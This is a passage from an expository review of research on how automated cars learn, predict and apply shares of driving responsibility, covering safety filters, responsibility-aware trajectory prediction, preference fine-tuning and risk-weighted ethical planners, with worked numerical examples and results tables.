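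Cosner and colleagues don't know the drivers' goals, so they adapt an approach from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019), which looks for the constraints that would make the recorded behaviour most likely. Suppose B had ten equally attractive moves and chose to brake gently. If all ten were permissible, the probability of that choice was 1 in 10. If a duty towards A ruled out five of the others, it was 1 in 5. Ruling out other moves always makes the recorded one more likely, whatever the driver wanted. The duty that makes the recorded driving most likely is therefore the strictest one that the driving still satisfies, and raising γ makes the duty stricter.

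The weights in the loss determine how strict the duty becomes. Raising γ slightly lowers the loss at a rate of 0.01 for every recording of a given situation, but raises it at a rate of 1 for every recording in which the driver contributed less than γ. If these were the only two terms, γ would settle at the level that about 99% of drivers reach.

One driver who brakes for an exit therefore has little influence, provided that other drivers in the same situation do not slow down. But if nearly everyone slows down there for some unrelated reason, such as a speed bump, the training treats their slowing as a duty towards the other car. It also treats widespread courtesy as a duty. In the head-on example, suppose the only recording shows car 1 at a speed of 0 and car 2 at −0.75. Their contributions are 1.5 and −1.5, which are also the highest γ's that fit the recording. Car 1 gets the larger share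 of responsibility whether it stopped to let car 2 through or was already parked there.

### What the first method learned in Boston

Cosner and colleagues trained the network on recordings of Boston's Seaport district from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They measured safety by how close two vehicles would come within the next second if both kept their speed and heading. The recordings didn't include lane directions, so the researchers left out pairs of vehicles whose headings differed by more than 100 degrees, which excludes most oncoming traffic. They also left out pedestrians.

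The learned shares look sensible. A driver generally has more responsibility towards a car in front than towards one behind, and a driver stopped at an intersection has a lot of responsibility towards a car already crossing. But some of those stopped drivers may have been waiting for a light or at a stop sign, and the method can't distinguish that from waiting for the other car.

They then used the learned shares in a safety filter and ran it in 120 simulated scenarios of ten seconds each. A model of human-like driving proposed the car's controls, and the researchers added an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration to make the driving irresponsible, so that the filter had something to correct. They compared the learned shares with an even split (γ = 0 for everyone) and with the worst-case rule:

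| | Worst-case rule | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |
| Recorded human driving that breaks the rule | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |

The experiment can't establish whether learning the shares of responsibility made the car safer than splitting responsibility equally. Safety violations fell by two-thirds, from 2.50% with an even split to 0.833% with the learned shares, but this difference is probably only two scenarios. Cosner and colleagues don't report the number of scenarios, though the percentages match 3 in 120 and 1 in 120. If the two rules were equally safe, chance alone would divide four violations at least as unevenly as 3 to 1 about six times in ten.

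The evidence against the worst-case rule is stronger. The car covered 6% more distance with the learned shares than with the worst-case rule, and spent about a third as much time off the road. Also, 44% of recorded human driving violates the worst-case rule, so people clearly don't drive that way. But an even split has nearly the same advantages, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from expecting other drivers to take some responsibility, and much less from learning their exact share.

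In the last row, people break the rule learned from human driving slightly more often than they break an even split. The reward for higher γ's probably explains at least part of this, because a stricter rule is easier to break. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how well the shares describe human driving, since a rule that required nothing of anyone would never be broken.

The safety proof doesn't strictly cover the simulated car either. Training discourages shares that add up to less than zero but doesn't rule them out. The filter also lets the car exceed a limit, with a penalty, when no available control would satisfy every limit.

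### Two crashes

The same quantities can help an investigator analyse a crash. At each moment, γ indicates how much responsibility the method assigned to a driver, and the limit shows whether the driver met that responsibility. Cosner and colleagues tried this on two collisions.

In the first, a car is crossing an intersection when another car hits it from behind. For more than two seconds before the crash, the car behind has the higher γ. It also breaks its limit badly several times, while the car in front mostly stays within its limit. Cosner and colleagues conclude that the car behind was responsible, and most people would agree.

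In the second, a car turns onto a road where another car is driving. At first the turning car has the higher γ, so it should stay out of the way. Once it has entered the lane and started to accelerate, the two cars' γ values become similar. Both cars break their limits, but just before the crash the car already on the road breaks its limit by much more because it keeps accelerating. Cosner and colleagues consider it irresponsible of the turning car to pull out, but hold the other car "ultimately culpable".

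That conclusion is more debatable, and RSS might well find both drivers at fault. Cosner and colleagues' method measures each driver's shortfall from moment to moment but has no formula for combining the shortfalls into one verdict. An investigator has to decide whether a bad turn three seconds before the crash matters more than a failure to brake in the last second. Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is subjective and that other analyses are possible.

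### A price on giving way

The method by Remy and colleagues, which they presented at the 2025 American Control Conference, uses a single filter for both cars. It finds the pair of controls that satisfies the safety condition while departing as little as possible from what the two drivers wanted, and γ determines how much each departure counts. In the head-on example, the filter minimises:

γ₁(u₁ − 1)² + γ₂(u₂ + 1)², subject to u₁ − u₂ ≤ 0.75

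The weights add up to 1, and each one penalizes changes to that driver's behaviour. If γ₁ is 0.2 and γ₂ is 0.8, changing car 2's speed is penalized four times as heavily, so the solution with the smallest total penalty changes car 1's speed four times as much. Of the 1.25 in speed that the cars have to give up, car 1 gives up 1 and car 2 gives up 0.25. Car 1 stops and car 2 continues at 0.75, the same result as with Cosner and colleagues' γ's of +1.5 and −1.5.

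The full formula also has a small penalty for any use of the controls, and it lets the cars break the safety condition, but with a large penalty. With the values Remy and colleagues chose for their traffic experiments, the speeds would be about 0.06 and −0.69 instead of 0 and −0.75.

The two methods describe the same result with very different numbers:

| | Cosner and colleagues | Remy and colleagues |
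|---|---|---|
| What γ does | Raises the minimum contribution | Makes it costlier to give way |
| A high γ means | More responsibility | Less responsibility |
| Even split between two cars | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Car 1, which stops | +1.5 | 0.2 |
| Car 2, which continues at 0.75 | −1.5 | 0.8 |

Using γ from one method in the other gives the greater duty to the wrong driver. The phrase "responsibility allocation" makes this mistake easy because it suggests that a driver with an allocation of 0.8 carries 80% of the responsibility, when in this example that driver does only 20% of the adjusting.

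The methods also differ in how an automated car could use them. Cosner and colleagues' limit applies to one driver at a time, so a car can follow its own limit without calculating what the other driver will do. Remy and colleagues' filter calculates both drivers' controls together. That works well for explaining a recording, but an automated car can carry out only its own half of the solution.

### Working backwards from the recording

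Remy and colleagues learn γ by running the filter in reverse. Suppose a recording shows car 1 at a speed of 0 and car 2 at −0.75, and the initial estimate is an even split. The filter then predicts speeds of 0.375 and −0.375, which is 0.375 too fast for car 1. In this example, lowering γ₁ by 0.1 lowers car 1's predicted speed by 0.125, so the program must lower γ₁ by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.2, to match the recording.

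This requires knowing how the filter's output changes with γ, even though that output is the solution to an optimisation problem. A differentiable optimiser calculates those rates of change along with the solution, so it can serve as the last layer of a neural network. The network estimates γ from the traffic situation and is trained to reduce the gap between predicted and recorded controls.

If both drivers can do what they want without breaking the safety condition, the filter changes nothing and the value of γ has no effect on the prediction. Uneventful driving therefore contains almost no information about responsibility. The most useful recordings are of near-conflicts, which are much rarer. Leung, who worked on both methods, has since received a five-year grant from the US National Science Foundation. Its aims include ways to generate data on how people behave at the edge of safety,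 according to *Karen Leung wins NSF CAREER Award to build autonomous systems* (Sprague, 2025).

Remy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial data. They chose values of γ, ran the filter to produce controls for two and for six agents, and added random noise. They then tried to recover the original values from 128 samples. The estimates quickly approached the correct values, even when γ changed over time. This confirms that the algorithm works when agents behave like the filter and the researchers know what each agent wanted, but neither condition is guaranteed on a road.

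### Swapping lanes in a simulator

For a test on human driving, Remy and colleagues used recordings from *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), in which 19 pairs of people drove 1,105 simulator trials of about five seconds each. The two drivers started in neighbouring lanes at around 65 mph and had to swap lanes within 135 metres without talking. The experimenters chose the starting positions to make it unclear who should go first. A speedometer, engine noise and a speed alarm discouraged people from driving as if in a video game.

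Lane swapping is useful for learning how drivers share responsibility because neither driver has the right of way, so any pattern in who yields has to come from the drivers themselves.

Remy and colleagues required the learned shares to be symmetric, so if the two cars trade places, their values of γ do too. This prevents the network from treating a driver differently just because the data file lists that driver first. It also reduces the data needed, because the network learns about both positions from one recording. When they trained on a single lane swap, the symmetric network handled the mirrored situation correctly, while an unconstrained one did so only after they added a copy of the recording with the cars exchanged to the training data.

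In that single recording, one car starts 3 metres behind the other but 2 metres per second faster, overtakes and changes lanes first. The slower car has more responsibility early on, when it has to brake before it can move over. The faster car's responsibility rises after it has passed, because its driver wants to change lanes but the other car is still in the way. The estimates closely follow the drivers' visible adjustments, which is expected because the method defines responsibility by those adjustments.

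Larger sets of recordings gave mixed results:

| Recordings used for training | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Cars start side by side at equal speed | Equal responsibility in every situation |
| A faster car starts behind and overtakes | The slower car is more responsible |
| All recordings | The slower car is more responsible |

The first result shows that the method fails when the cars start level. Sometimes one driver yields and sometimes the other does, but the network can output only one value of γ for each situation. It therefore averages the examples to an even split, even though one driver may have done most of the yielding in each trial. A later model by Remy and colleagues addresses this by learning a range of possible shares for each situation.

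The data preparation may have contributed to the failure. In the original experiment, the car in the left lane passed in front in only 38% of the trials with equal starting speeds, so drivers seemed to have a preference. Remy and colleagues added a mirror image of every recording to remove any effect of the starting lane. This stops the network from learning a quirk of the simulator, but it would also hide any real convention, such as giving priority to the car on the right.

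The second result was almost certain because they had selected recordings in which the faster car overtook. The third is more informative because they did not select those recordings by outcome. When the cars' speeds differed, the faster car passed in front in 67% to 93% of trials, depending on the starting conditions, and the network learned this tendency.

From the lane-swapping data, the method learns that a driver who comes up fast from behind has less responsibility, because other people tend to get out of the way. In Boston, Cosner and colleagues found that the driver behind has more responsibility when following a car down a street. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because the situations are different. But an automated car that learned its duties from the lane-swapping data would learn that approaching faster entitles it to go first.

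### What did the driver want?

Remy and colleagues avoid the question of choice or need by assuming they know each driver's desired control. For the lane swaps, they wrote a formula by hand in which each driver wants to steer towards the other lane, more urgently as the road runs out. In the formula, the driver in front also wants to speed up to open a gap, and the driver behind wants to hold a steady speed.

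The estimated responsibility depends directly on these assumptions. Suppose again that a recording of the head-on example shows speeds of 0 and −0.75, and that car 2's driver wanted −1. Only the assumption about car 1 changes:

| Speed that car 1's driver wanted | Car 1 gave up | Car 2 gave up | γ₁ | γ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

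The cars move identically in every row, but car 1's share of the adjustment falls from 80% to 50%. If car 1's driver wanted to stop anyway, that driver gave up nothing and car 2 did all the adjusting. In the lane swaps, too, if the driver in front was content to hold a steady speed, the formula wrongly counts this as a sacrifice, because it is based on the assumption that the driver wanted to accelerate.

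Cosner and colleagues' regularisation doesn't need this assumption, but it can't use the information. It gives car 1 a γ of +1.5 in every row of the table. An engineer can therefore either guess what drivers want, in which case the accuracy of the shares depends on the guess, or treat everything drivers consistently do as a duty. Remy and colleagues say it isn't clear how to improve on their handwritten formula, and propose learning desired controls from data. Recordings of the same drivers on an empty road would help, because they would show how the drivers behave when they have nobody to accommodate.

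The shares can also be set without learning from recordings. In game theory, the usual solution for players with a shared constraint makes each equally responsible for satisfying it. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) drops this requirement, so a designer can give a robot more of the responsibility than a human. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) learns the division that most improves the welfare of the whole group. If braking is a greater burden for a loaded lorry than for a small car, such a method could assign most of the braking to the car, even on a road where drivers normally make the lorry wait.

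## How does responsibility enter the prediction of other drivers?

An automated car at the merge could better predict whether B will brake if it had an estimate of how much responsibility B's driver was likely to take. Some researchers therefore build responsibility into the predictor. They either attach responsibility scores to variables already in the predictor, or have the model estimate each driver's share of responsibility and use it to calculate how the cars will move.

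### Giving hidden variables a meaning

A predictor often has to produce several possible futures for the same scene. Many do this with hidden variables, which are numbers the model draws at random and combines with what it knows about the scene. With one draw, the model might predict that B brakes, and with another, that B holds its speed. The model learns to use these variables in whatever way works best in training, so an engineer can see that the two forecasts differ but can't easily tell what the difference means.

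In *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility*, Hsu, Leung and colleagues give the predictor's hidden variables a meaning. They use counterfactual comparisons to score how much each driver considers others' welfare, sort each driver's sequence of scores into levels, and tie the hidden variables to those levels. An engineer could then read the forecast in which B brakes as the one in which B's driver is highly responsible.

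Remy and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that Hsu and colleagues distinguish safety responsibility from courtesy responsibility. The merge shows how the two might differ. Suppose A has plenty of ramp left and can stop comfortably. A waits two seconds if B brakes and ten if B holds its speed. Holding speed delays A by eight more seconds but endangers nobody, so it affects only courtesy. If A is running out of ramp and can no longer stop, the same choice by B affects safety.

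Hsu and colleagues added the levels to an existing predictor and tested it on nuScenes, which also supplied Cosner and colleagues' Boston recordings. They report that the forecasts were interpretable and still accurate. But someone has to design the scores by hand, and the hidden variables can only represent what the scores measure. If a courtesy score counted every slowdown near a ramp as considerate, a forecast labelled "courteous" might just show a driver slowing for an exit.

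Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, infer a related quantity from each driver's recent movements. They use social value orientation, a measure from social psychology of how people weigh their own benefit against other people's. It takes the form of an angle, α, and drivers tend to choose paths that score highly on:

own benefit × cos α + others' benefit × sin α

A driver at 0° cares only about their own benefit, and a driver at 45° weighs their own benefit and that of others equally. Suppose holding speed is worth 10 to B and 2 to the others, while braking is worth 7 to B and 8 to the others. B holds its speed at 0°, changes to braking at about 27°, and still brakes at 45°.

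The model assigns a probability to each possible angle, updates it as the driver moves, and bases its forecasts on these probabilities. It also uses the automated car's planned path, so its forecast for B can depend on what A is about to do. Zhou and colleagues found that both features improved accuracy in tests on highway recordings.

Remy and colleagues object to equating responsibility with concern for others' welfare. Measuring that concern requires knowing each driver's goals, which may mix speed, comfort, safety and effort. It also requires assuming that drivers choose nearly the best path for those goals. The researchers' own approach needs fewer assumptions, though engineers still have to guess each driver's desired control.

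### Drawing shares at random

The earlier method by Remy and colleagues allows only one value of γ per situation, with a high γ meaning less responsibility, so it splits responsibility evenly when either driver might yield. Their 2026 model instead learns how likely each division of responsibility is. To make a forecast, it draws one set of γ's at random, and a safety filter turns them into accelerations for all the cars. Repeating the draw gives other possible futures.

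The improved filter applies a safety condition to every pair of cars at once, so a group of six cars has to satisfy 15 conditions. With more than two cars, the earlier version considered only the least safe pair.

No recording contains correct values of γ, which exists only inside the model, so the model learns from the drivers' recorded accelerations instead. During training, part of the network sees the last few seconds of traffic and the acceleration that each driver chose. It compresses this information into hidden variables, z. Further layers convert z into a γ for each driver, and the filter converts the γ's into predicted accelerations. Training then reduces this loss:

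Loss = mismatch between predicted and recorded accelerations + gap between q(z | scene, accelerations) and p(z | scene)

The first term improves γ as in the earlier method, by working backwards through the filter.

The other term keeps two estimates of z, q and p, close together during training. The model makes q from the scene and the drivers' future accelerations, and p from the scene alone. On the road it has to rely on p, because the future accelerations aren't available. This design is called a conditional variational autoencoder, and Hsu and colleagues used one too.

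The hidden variable z follows a bell curve, which makes training easier, and extra layers convert z into γ. Treating γ itself as the hidden variable would be simpler, but a bell curve has only one peak. If either driver might yield, the distribution of γ should have two peaks, one for each possibility. The layers between z and γ can turn the single peak into two.

Remy and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which two agents approach each other in a corridor. In the most uneven cases, γ was around 0.8 for one agent and 0.2 for the other, and either agent was equally likely to have the higher value. The model recovered both possibilities. This was a favourable test, because the researchers had used the same filter to generate the data.

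### What the extra meaning costs

For a test on human driving, Remy and colleagues used five minutes of drone footage of one intersection, which gave about 30,000 data points, and set aside a fifth of these for testing. The model received up to three seconds of history for up to six nearby cars. They assumed that every driver wanted to travel at 10 metres per second, the highest speed at that intersection.

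They tried five versions with different restrictions on γ and compared them with two simpler methods. The forecasts covered one second, and a forecast counted as a miss if it was ever more than a metre off:

| Method | Average error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predict accelerations directly | 0.140 m | 1.27% |
| γ's between 0 and 1, adding up to 1 | 0.178 m | 10.1% |
| γ at least 0 | 0.185 m | 9.80% |
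| γ between −1 and 1 | 0.209 m | 8.83% |
| γ may be slightly negative | 0.216 m | 8.74% |
| No restriction on γ | 0.221 m | 9.31% |
| Assume drivers follow their desired control | 0.406 m | 49.3% |

All five versions are much better than assuming that drivers follow their desired control. Their average error is only 4 to 8 centimetres larger than that of direct prediction, but they miss about seven or eight times as often. The misses are probably the more serious problem, since a planner can easily leave a few centimetres of extra room but may not be able to recover from a large error.

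Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising because the responsibility model has to express every movement as a compromise between an assumed desire and a safety condition, while the direct predictor can output any acceleration.

The two versions with the smallest average errors are also the least informative. Most drivers in the footage were travelling at a nearly constant speed, and these versions learned to give every driver the same γ in every situation. Each driver's γ was 0 when γ had to be at least 0, and an equal share of 1 when the γ's had to add up to 1.

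With a γ of 0, the desired controls drop out of the filter, which is left with a small penalty for accelerating or braking at all. This version is so accurate because it predicts that every car will keep its speed unless two cars get too close, which is usually right. But it can't distinguish a driver who gives way from one who doesn't. The other three versions have average errors about 50% to 60% larger than direct prediction, which is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making the model interpretable.

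Those three versions allow γ to be negative. When no other car is close enough to matter, the filter's formula reduces to:

predicted acceleration = γ × desired acceleration / (γ + β)

Here β is the small penalty for using the controls. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model assumes that a driver wants to accelerate at 1 m/s². The filter predicts an acceleration of 0.8 m/s² if γ is 0.4, a steady speed if γ is 0, and braking at 1 m/s² if γ is −0.05.

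Negative values help the model reproduce unusual driving, so these versions miss slightly less often. But they also let braking that has nothing to do with other cars lower γ. A driver who stops at a stop sign on an empty road could get a very low γ, as if they were taking a lot of responsibility towards someone.

The estimates look sensible in a sequence that Remy and colleagues examine closely. A blue car reaches the intersection first, a red car edges forward while waiting for it to pass, and a green car arrives last. The blue car's γ stays high throughout, so it has little responsibility. Early on, the green car's γ has two peaks, because the car could still speed up or slow down. As the green car gets closer, its γ shifts towards negative values and the red car's shifts towards 1, which leaves the green car with most of the responsibility. This fits the convention that whoever arrives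 first goes first. However, it is only one sequence, and the researchers judged it by their own intuition.

The paper presents the model as a way to understand how people share responsibility and explicitly says it isn't a forecasting method. It would also be slow for forecasting, since one inference takes about 0.46 seconds and a moving car needs new forecasts several times a second.

### Learning from preferences instead

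Engineers can also try to make a model's driving more acceptable without defining responsibility. They collect pairs of possible paths, record which one in each pair is better, and fine-tune the model to favour the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation, reduces this loss for each pair:

Loss = −log σ(β log(p_w / p_w⁰) − β log(p_l / p_l⁰))

Here p_w is the probability the model gives to the preferred path, and p_l is the probability it gives to the rejected one. The superscript 0 marks their values before fine-tuning. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its original version. With β at 1, if the preferred path's probability rises from 10% to 15% and the rejected path's falls from 20% to 10%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.29.

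Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Waymo, used this method in *VL-DPO* on a model that forecasts the automated car's own path. For each scene, the model generated 12 candidate paths, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images, used camera views and overhead maps to pick the best one. Pairing its choice with each of the other 11 gave 11 comparisons.

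They evaluated the results on 479 scenes for which human raters had scored three paths from 0 to 10. A forecast gets a score based on the rated path it matches. The distances in the last column are averages over five seconds:

| Fine-tuning | Rater score | Distance from the raters' favourite path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| AI preferences only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the raters' favourite path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
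| Imitation and human preferences | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and AI preferences | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Training on preferences alone raised the score slightly but moved the forecasts further from the path that raters liked best. This can happen because a comparison only shows which of two paths is better, and both may be poor. Imitation gives the model a good path to aim for, and preferences then help it avoid worse ones. The AI's preferences led to a higher score than the human ones, possibly because there were 11 AI comparisons per scene and only three human ones. The human preferences brought the forecasts closest to the path that raters liked best.

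"Preference" can also mean something much closer to accuracy. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, Tian and Goel (2025) fine-tuned a model that simulates whole traffic scenes. For each recorded scene, the model generated 64 versions of what might happen next. They treated the 16 most like the recording as preferred and the 16 least like it as rejected, without using human raters.

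Realism depended heavily on how the program measured similarity. Comparing only positions lowered realism from 0.721 to 0.714 on a standard measure, while comparing collisions, distance from the road's edge, clearance from others, control effort and speed raised it to 0.739. Tian and Goel chose the weights for these features, counting collisions ten times as much as speed. They also found that fine-tuning on too few comparisons made the model less realistic, because it over-optimised an incomplete signal.

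Neither method has a separate term for who should give way. This is partly an advantage, because raters can respond to things that nobody has put into a formula. But a rater who prefers the path on which A waits for B may think that B had priority or may just find that path smoother, and the model receives the same comparison either way. Engineers therefore can't read a division of responsibility from the result, whereas they can at least try to with γ.

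### When the other driver is irresponsible

Fine-tuning towards better paths makes sense for the automated car's own driving, because the car can follow the path it selects, but it can't make B's driver do the same. If the model predicts that B will behave more responsibly than B's driver does, the planner may choose a path that needs room B doesn't make.

Suppose A's planner assigns a penalty of 5 to waiting. Merging has a penalty of 0 if B brakes and 100 if B doesn't. If one driver in ten would fail to brake, the expected penalty for merging is 10, so A should wait. If the predictor is biased towards responsible behaviour and underestimates the risk as one in fifty, A calculates an expected penalty of 2 and merges. The Google car that hit a bus in 2016 had also relied on another driver to yield.

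The design of some predictors may make this error more likely. *From Cues to Horizons* (2026) describes recent work that adds the likelihood and severity of collisions to the training loss. Some of this work aims to improve accuracy in dangerous situations, which a planner needs. Other work aims "to encourage safer predictions", but a model that learns to avoid predicting collisions could easily miss a real one.

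The filter used by Remy and colleagues has a related problem. It assumes that drivers will together avoid a collision, apart from violations that carry a heavy penalty, and γ only determines how they divide the work. In the earlier head-on example, changing the shares affects which car slows down, but the closing speed stays at about 0.75. The model can forecast that either car will stop, but it can hardly forecast that both will keep going at full speed. Drawing many values of γ doesn't help, because all of them describe drivers who cooperate enough to stay safe.

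Even a predictor with no such leaning can underestimate the danger. Zhao and Soatto (2025) point out in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* that behaviour like jaywalking or running a red light is rare in training data, so predictors assign it too low a probability.

One approach is to forecast a range of behaviour that includes careless driving, and to have the planner allow for it. Zhao and Soatto generate one set of forecasts with a predictor trained on ordinary traffic, and a second, hostile set by steering the same predictor towards movements that would collide with the path the car is considering. The planner then averages the path's score over two ordinary forecasts and eight hostile ones. The 80% weight on hostile forecasts is a deliberate choice about caution, not an estimate of how many drivers are reckless, and it leaves the predictor's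 estimate of ordinary behaviour unchanged.

They tested the planner in simulation with a pedestrian who either runs across the road, so the car has to slow down, or walks slowly, so the car should speed up slightly and pass first. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Forecasts that the planner uses | Running pedestrian | Slow pedestrian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasts, averaged | 59.2 | 100.0 | 79.6 |
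| Worst of the ordinary forecasts | 91.9 | 49.0 | 70.5 |
| Ordinary and hostile forecasts, averaged | 74.2 | 100.0 | 87.1 |

Planning for the worst ordinary forecast works best when the pedestrian runs but badly when the pedestrian walks, because the car slows down when it should have gone. Hostile forecasts alone average only 62.1. The mixture has the best average, but it still scores well below the most cautious planner when the pedestrian runs. When another vehicle runs a red light, the mixture scores 87.2, against 79.2 for ordinary forecasts. The researchers built these scenarios around dangerous behaviour. On the standard benchmark, all the planners they compared it with scored between 91 and 92, so the benefit is hard to see in everyday traffic.

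The car can also learn about the particular driver it meets at a merge. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes estimating other drivers' willingness to yield as part of merging. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), the merging car starts with probabilities that the other driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative. It then makes a small move chosen to reveal which type the driver is, and updates the probabilities based on the driver's response.

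Suppose A starts with a 20% probability that B is aggressive, 50% that B is neutral and 30% that B is cooperative. A edges towards the line, and B doesn't slow down. If aggressive drivers respond that way 90% of the time, neutral ones 50% and cooperative ones 10%, the probabilities become about 39%, 54% and 7%, so A has good reason to expect less help from B.

The planner in that work also measures how bad the worst outcomes are on average (the conditional value at risk), so a small chance of a very bad result still affects its choice. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) uses a similar belief about the speed the other driver intends to reach. When the other car seems likely to go first, the automated car slows to yield.

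A scale from aggressive to cooperative doesn't cover every dangerous driver, though. B's driver may usually be considerate but be distracted by a phone. B's past courtesy then raises the predicted chance that B will give way, even though the distraction makes that less likely. A forecast of responsibility therefore has to allow for drivers who would give way if they knew they had to. People make the same distinction between unwilling and unaware drivers when they assign blame.

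These predictions also affect which drivers the automated car inconveniences. In a simulation from *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the merging car estimated the other drivers' styles and pulled in ahead of a cautious driver instead of an aggressive one. When all the drivers were aggressive, it slowed down until it could join. The paper argues that this matches what human drivers expect, but it also means that drivers who leave more room are more likely to have a car merge in front of them.

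## How does responsibility change what the automated car itself does?

Even if A can predict perfectly that B will brake, A's planner must still decide whether to make B brake. It generates many candidate paths, scores each one, and chooses the best. A safety filter with learned shares of responsibility, like the one that Cosner and colleagues simulated on Boston streets, only corrects the car's control after the planner has chosen a path. Responsibility can also affect the choice itself, when the planner compares the paths.

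Suppose an automated car, A, can either merge ahead of driver B or wait. B may be driving normally with the right of way, or may have closed the gap by speeding. Most onlookers would judge these cases differently, but some planning formulas treat them the same.

### Discounting the risk to whoever is responsible

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner designed to distribute risk fairly. In this planner, a person's risk is the probability of a collision times the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate depends on the speeds and masses involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Age and gender are deliberately excluded.

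The planner first rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. It then compares the remaining paths by comfort, progress and risk. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the risk part as:

Risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × inequality + w_M × worst harm − (w_B / n) × Σ rᵢRᵢ

The w's are weights and n is the number of road users. Inequality is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. Worst harm is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, rescaled to be comparable with the other terms. Geisslinger combines these principles because each can give bad results alone. For example, minimising average risk could put one person in great danger to slightly reduce the risk to several others.

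The last term represents the responsibility principle. Rᵢ is the risk to person i, and rᵢ is that person's responsibility for it, from 0 to just under 1. Subtracting this term leaves only a fraction (1 − rᵢ) of each person's risk in the average. If B's responsibility is 0.6, A's planner counts 40% of the risk to B.

This can change A's decision. Suppose A can merge ahead of B or brake hard on the ramp, where the car behind might hit it:

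| A's path | Risk to A | Risk to B | Average if B is not responsible | Average if B's responsibility is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Brake hard | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0135 |

The inequality is the same for both paths. If the worst possible harm is also the same, A brakes for the ordinary driver but merges ahead of the speeding one.

Geisslinger and colleagues derive responsibility from three things. The first is whether the person broke a traffic rule, which the program checks by calculating where each road user could legally go. The second is the danger a vehicle poses because of its mass, so motorists always have a little responsibility. The third is the range of options each driver had, which usually counts against the rear driver in a rear-end collision. These can conflict at the merge, where B is driving legally in its own lane but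 becomes the rear driver as soon as A moves in. The researchers leave the values of r to future work, so the method doesn't yet determine what A should do.

The researchers defend the discount partly as a deterrent. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop, some may step out in front of them on purpose. But the researchers acknowledge that the car can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

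If the discount were too large, the car could punish responsible people, because its planner could rate a path as better for putting them at more risk. Geisslinger tries to prevent this by keeping r below 1 and giving the discount the same weight as the average, so that nobody's risk counts as negative.

That safeguard can fail because the formula also penalises inequality. Suppose w_B is 0.53 and w_E is 0.12, as in the thesis, and B's responsibility is 0.8. The first path carries a risk of 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B, giving a total penalty of 0.0147, leaving out worst harm. The second path carries the same risk for A but 0.03 for B. Its penalty is only 0.0134, because the risks are more equal and the planner counts only a fifth of B's. The planner would therefore choose the second path, although it triples B's risk and makes nobody safer. Without the responsibility discount, it would choose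 the first. Engineers could prevent this by rejecting any path that raises someone's risk, compared with another available path, without reducing anyone else's.

The responsibility term is also untested. Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, but they left the term out because the other road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react, so only the automated car could avoid a collision. Their university planned to try the software on a research vehicle in real traffic, where other people do react (TUM, 2023).

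For the other principles, Geisslinger took the weights from a survey in which 247 people chose between pairs of risk distributions. On average, the weights from their answers were 53.5% for average risk, 34.7% for worst harm and 11.7% for equality. The survey didn't cover responsibility, most participants were men, and Germans were heavily overrepresented.

The simulations compared this planner with one that ignored risk and one that minimised only its own. The table adds up the harm from all the collisions:

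| Harm to | Ignores risk | Minimises its own risk | Ethical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automated car | 12.30 | 8.97 | 9.48 |
| Everyone else | 16.38 | 6.57 | 5.73 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists (included above) | 7.75 | 3.41 | 1.50 |
| Total | 28.68 | 15.54 | 15.21 |

Most of the reduction comes from considering risk at all. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner moves some harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the car's occupants, but its total harm is only 2% lower. One collision can add as much as 1 point, so even the difference for pedestrians and cyclists could come from a few crashes.

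### Weighing the other driver's interests

In an older approach, the car weighs other drivers' interests without considering who is responsible. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) used social value orientation, the angle that SocialTraj later inferred for other drivers. An engineer can also set this angle for the automated car, which then uses the same formula to choose its own path. The larger the angle, the more weight the car gives to others' benefit, and at 90° it weighs only their benefit. A negative angle makes the car competitive, so the formula counts the other driver's loss as a gain. Suppose merging first is worth 8 to A and 3 to B, while waiting is worth 4 to A and 9 to B. A merges if its angle is below about 34° and waits if it is above.

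Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, instead added a penalty for inconveniencing the other driver:

A's cost = A's own cost + λ × (B's cost − B's cost in a comparison case)

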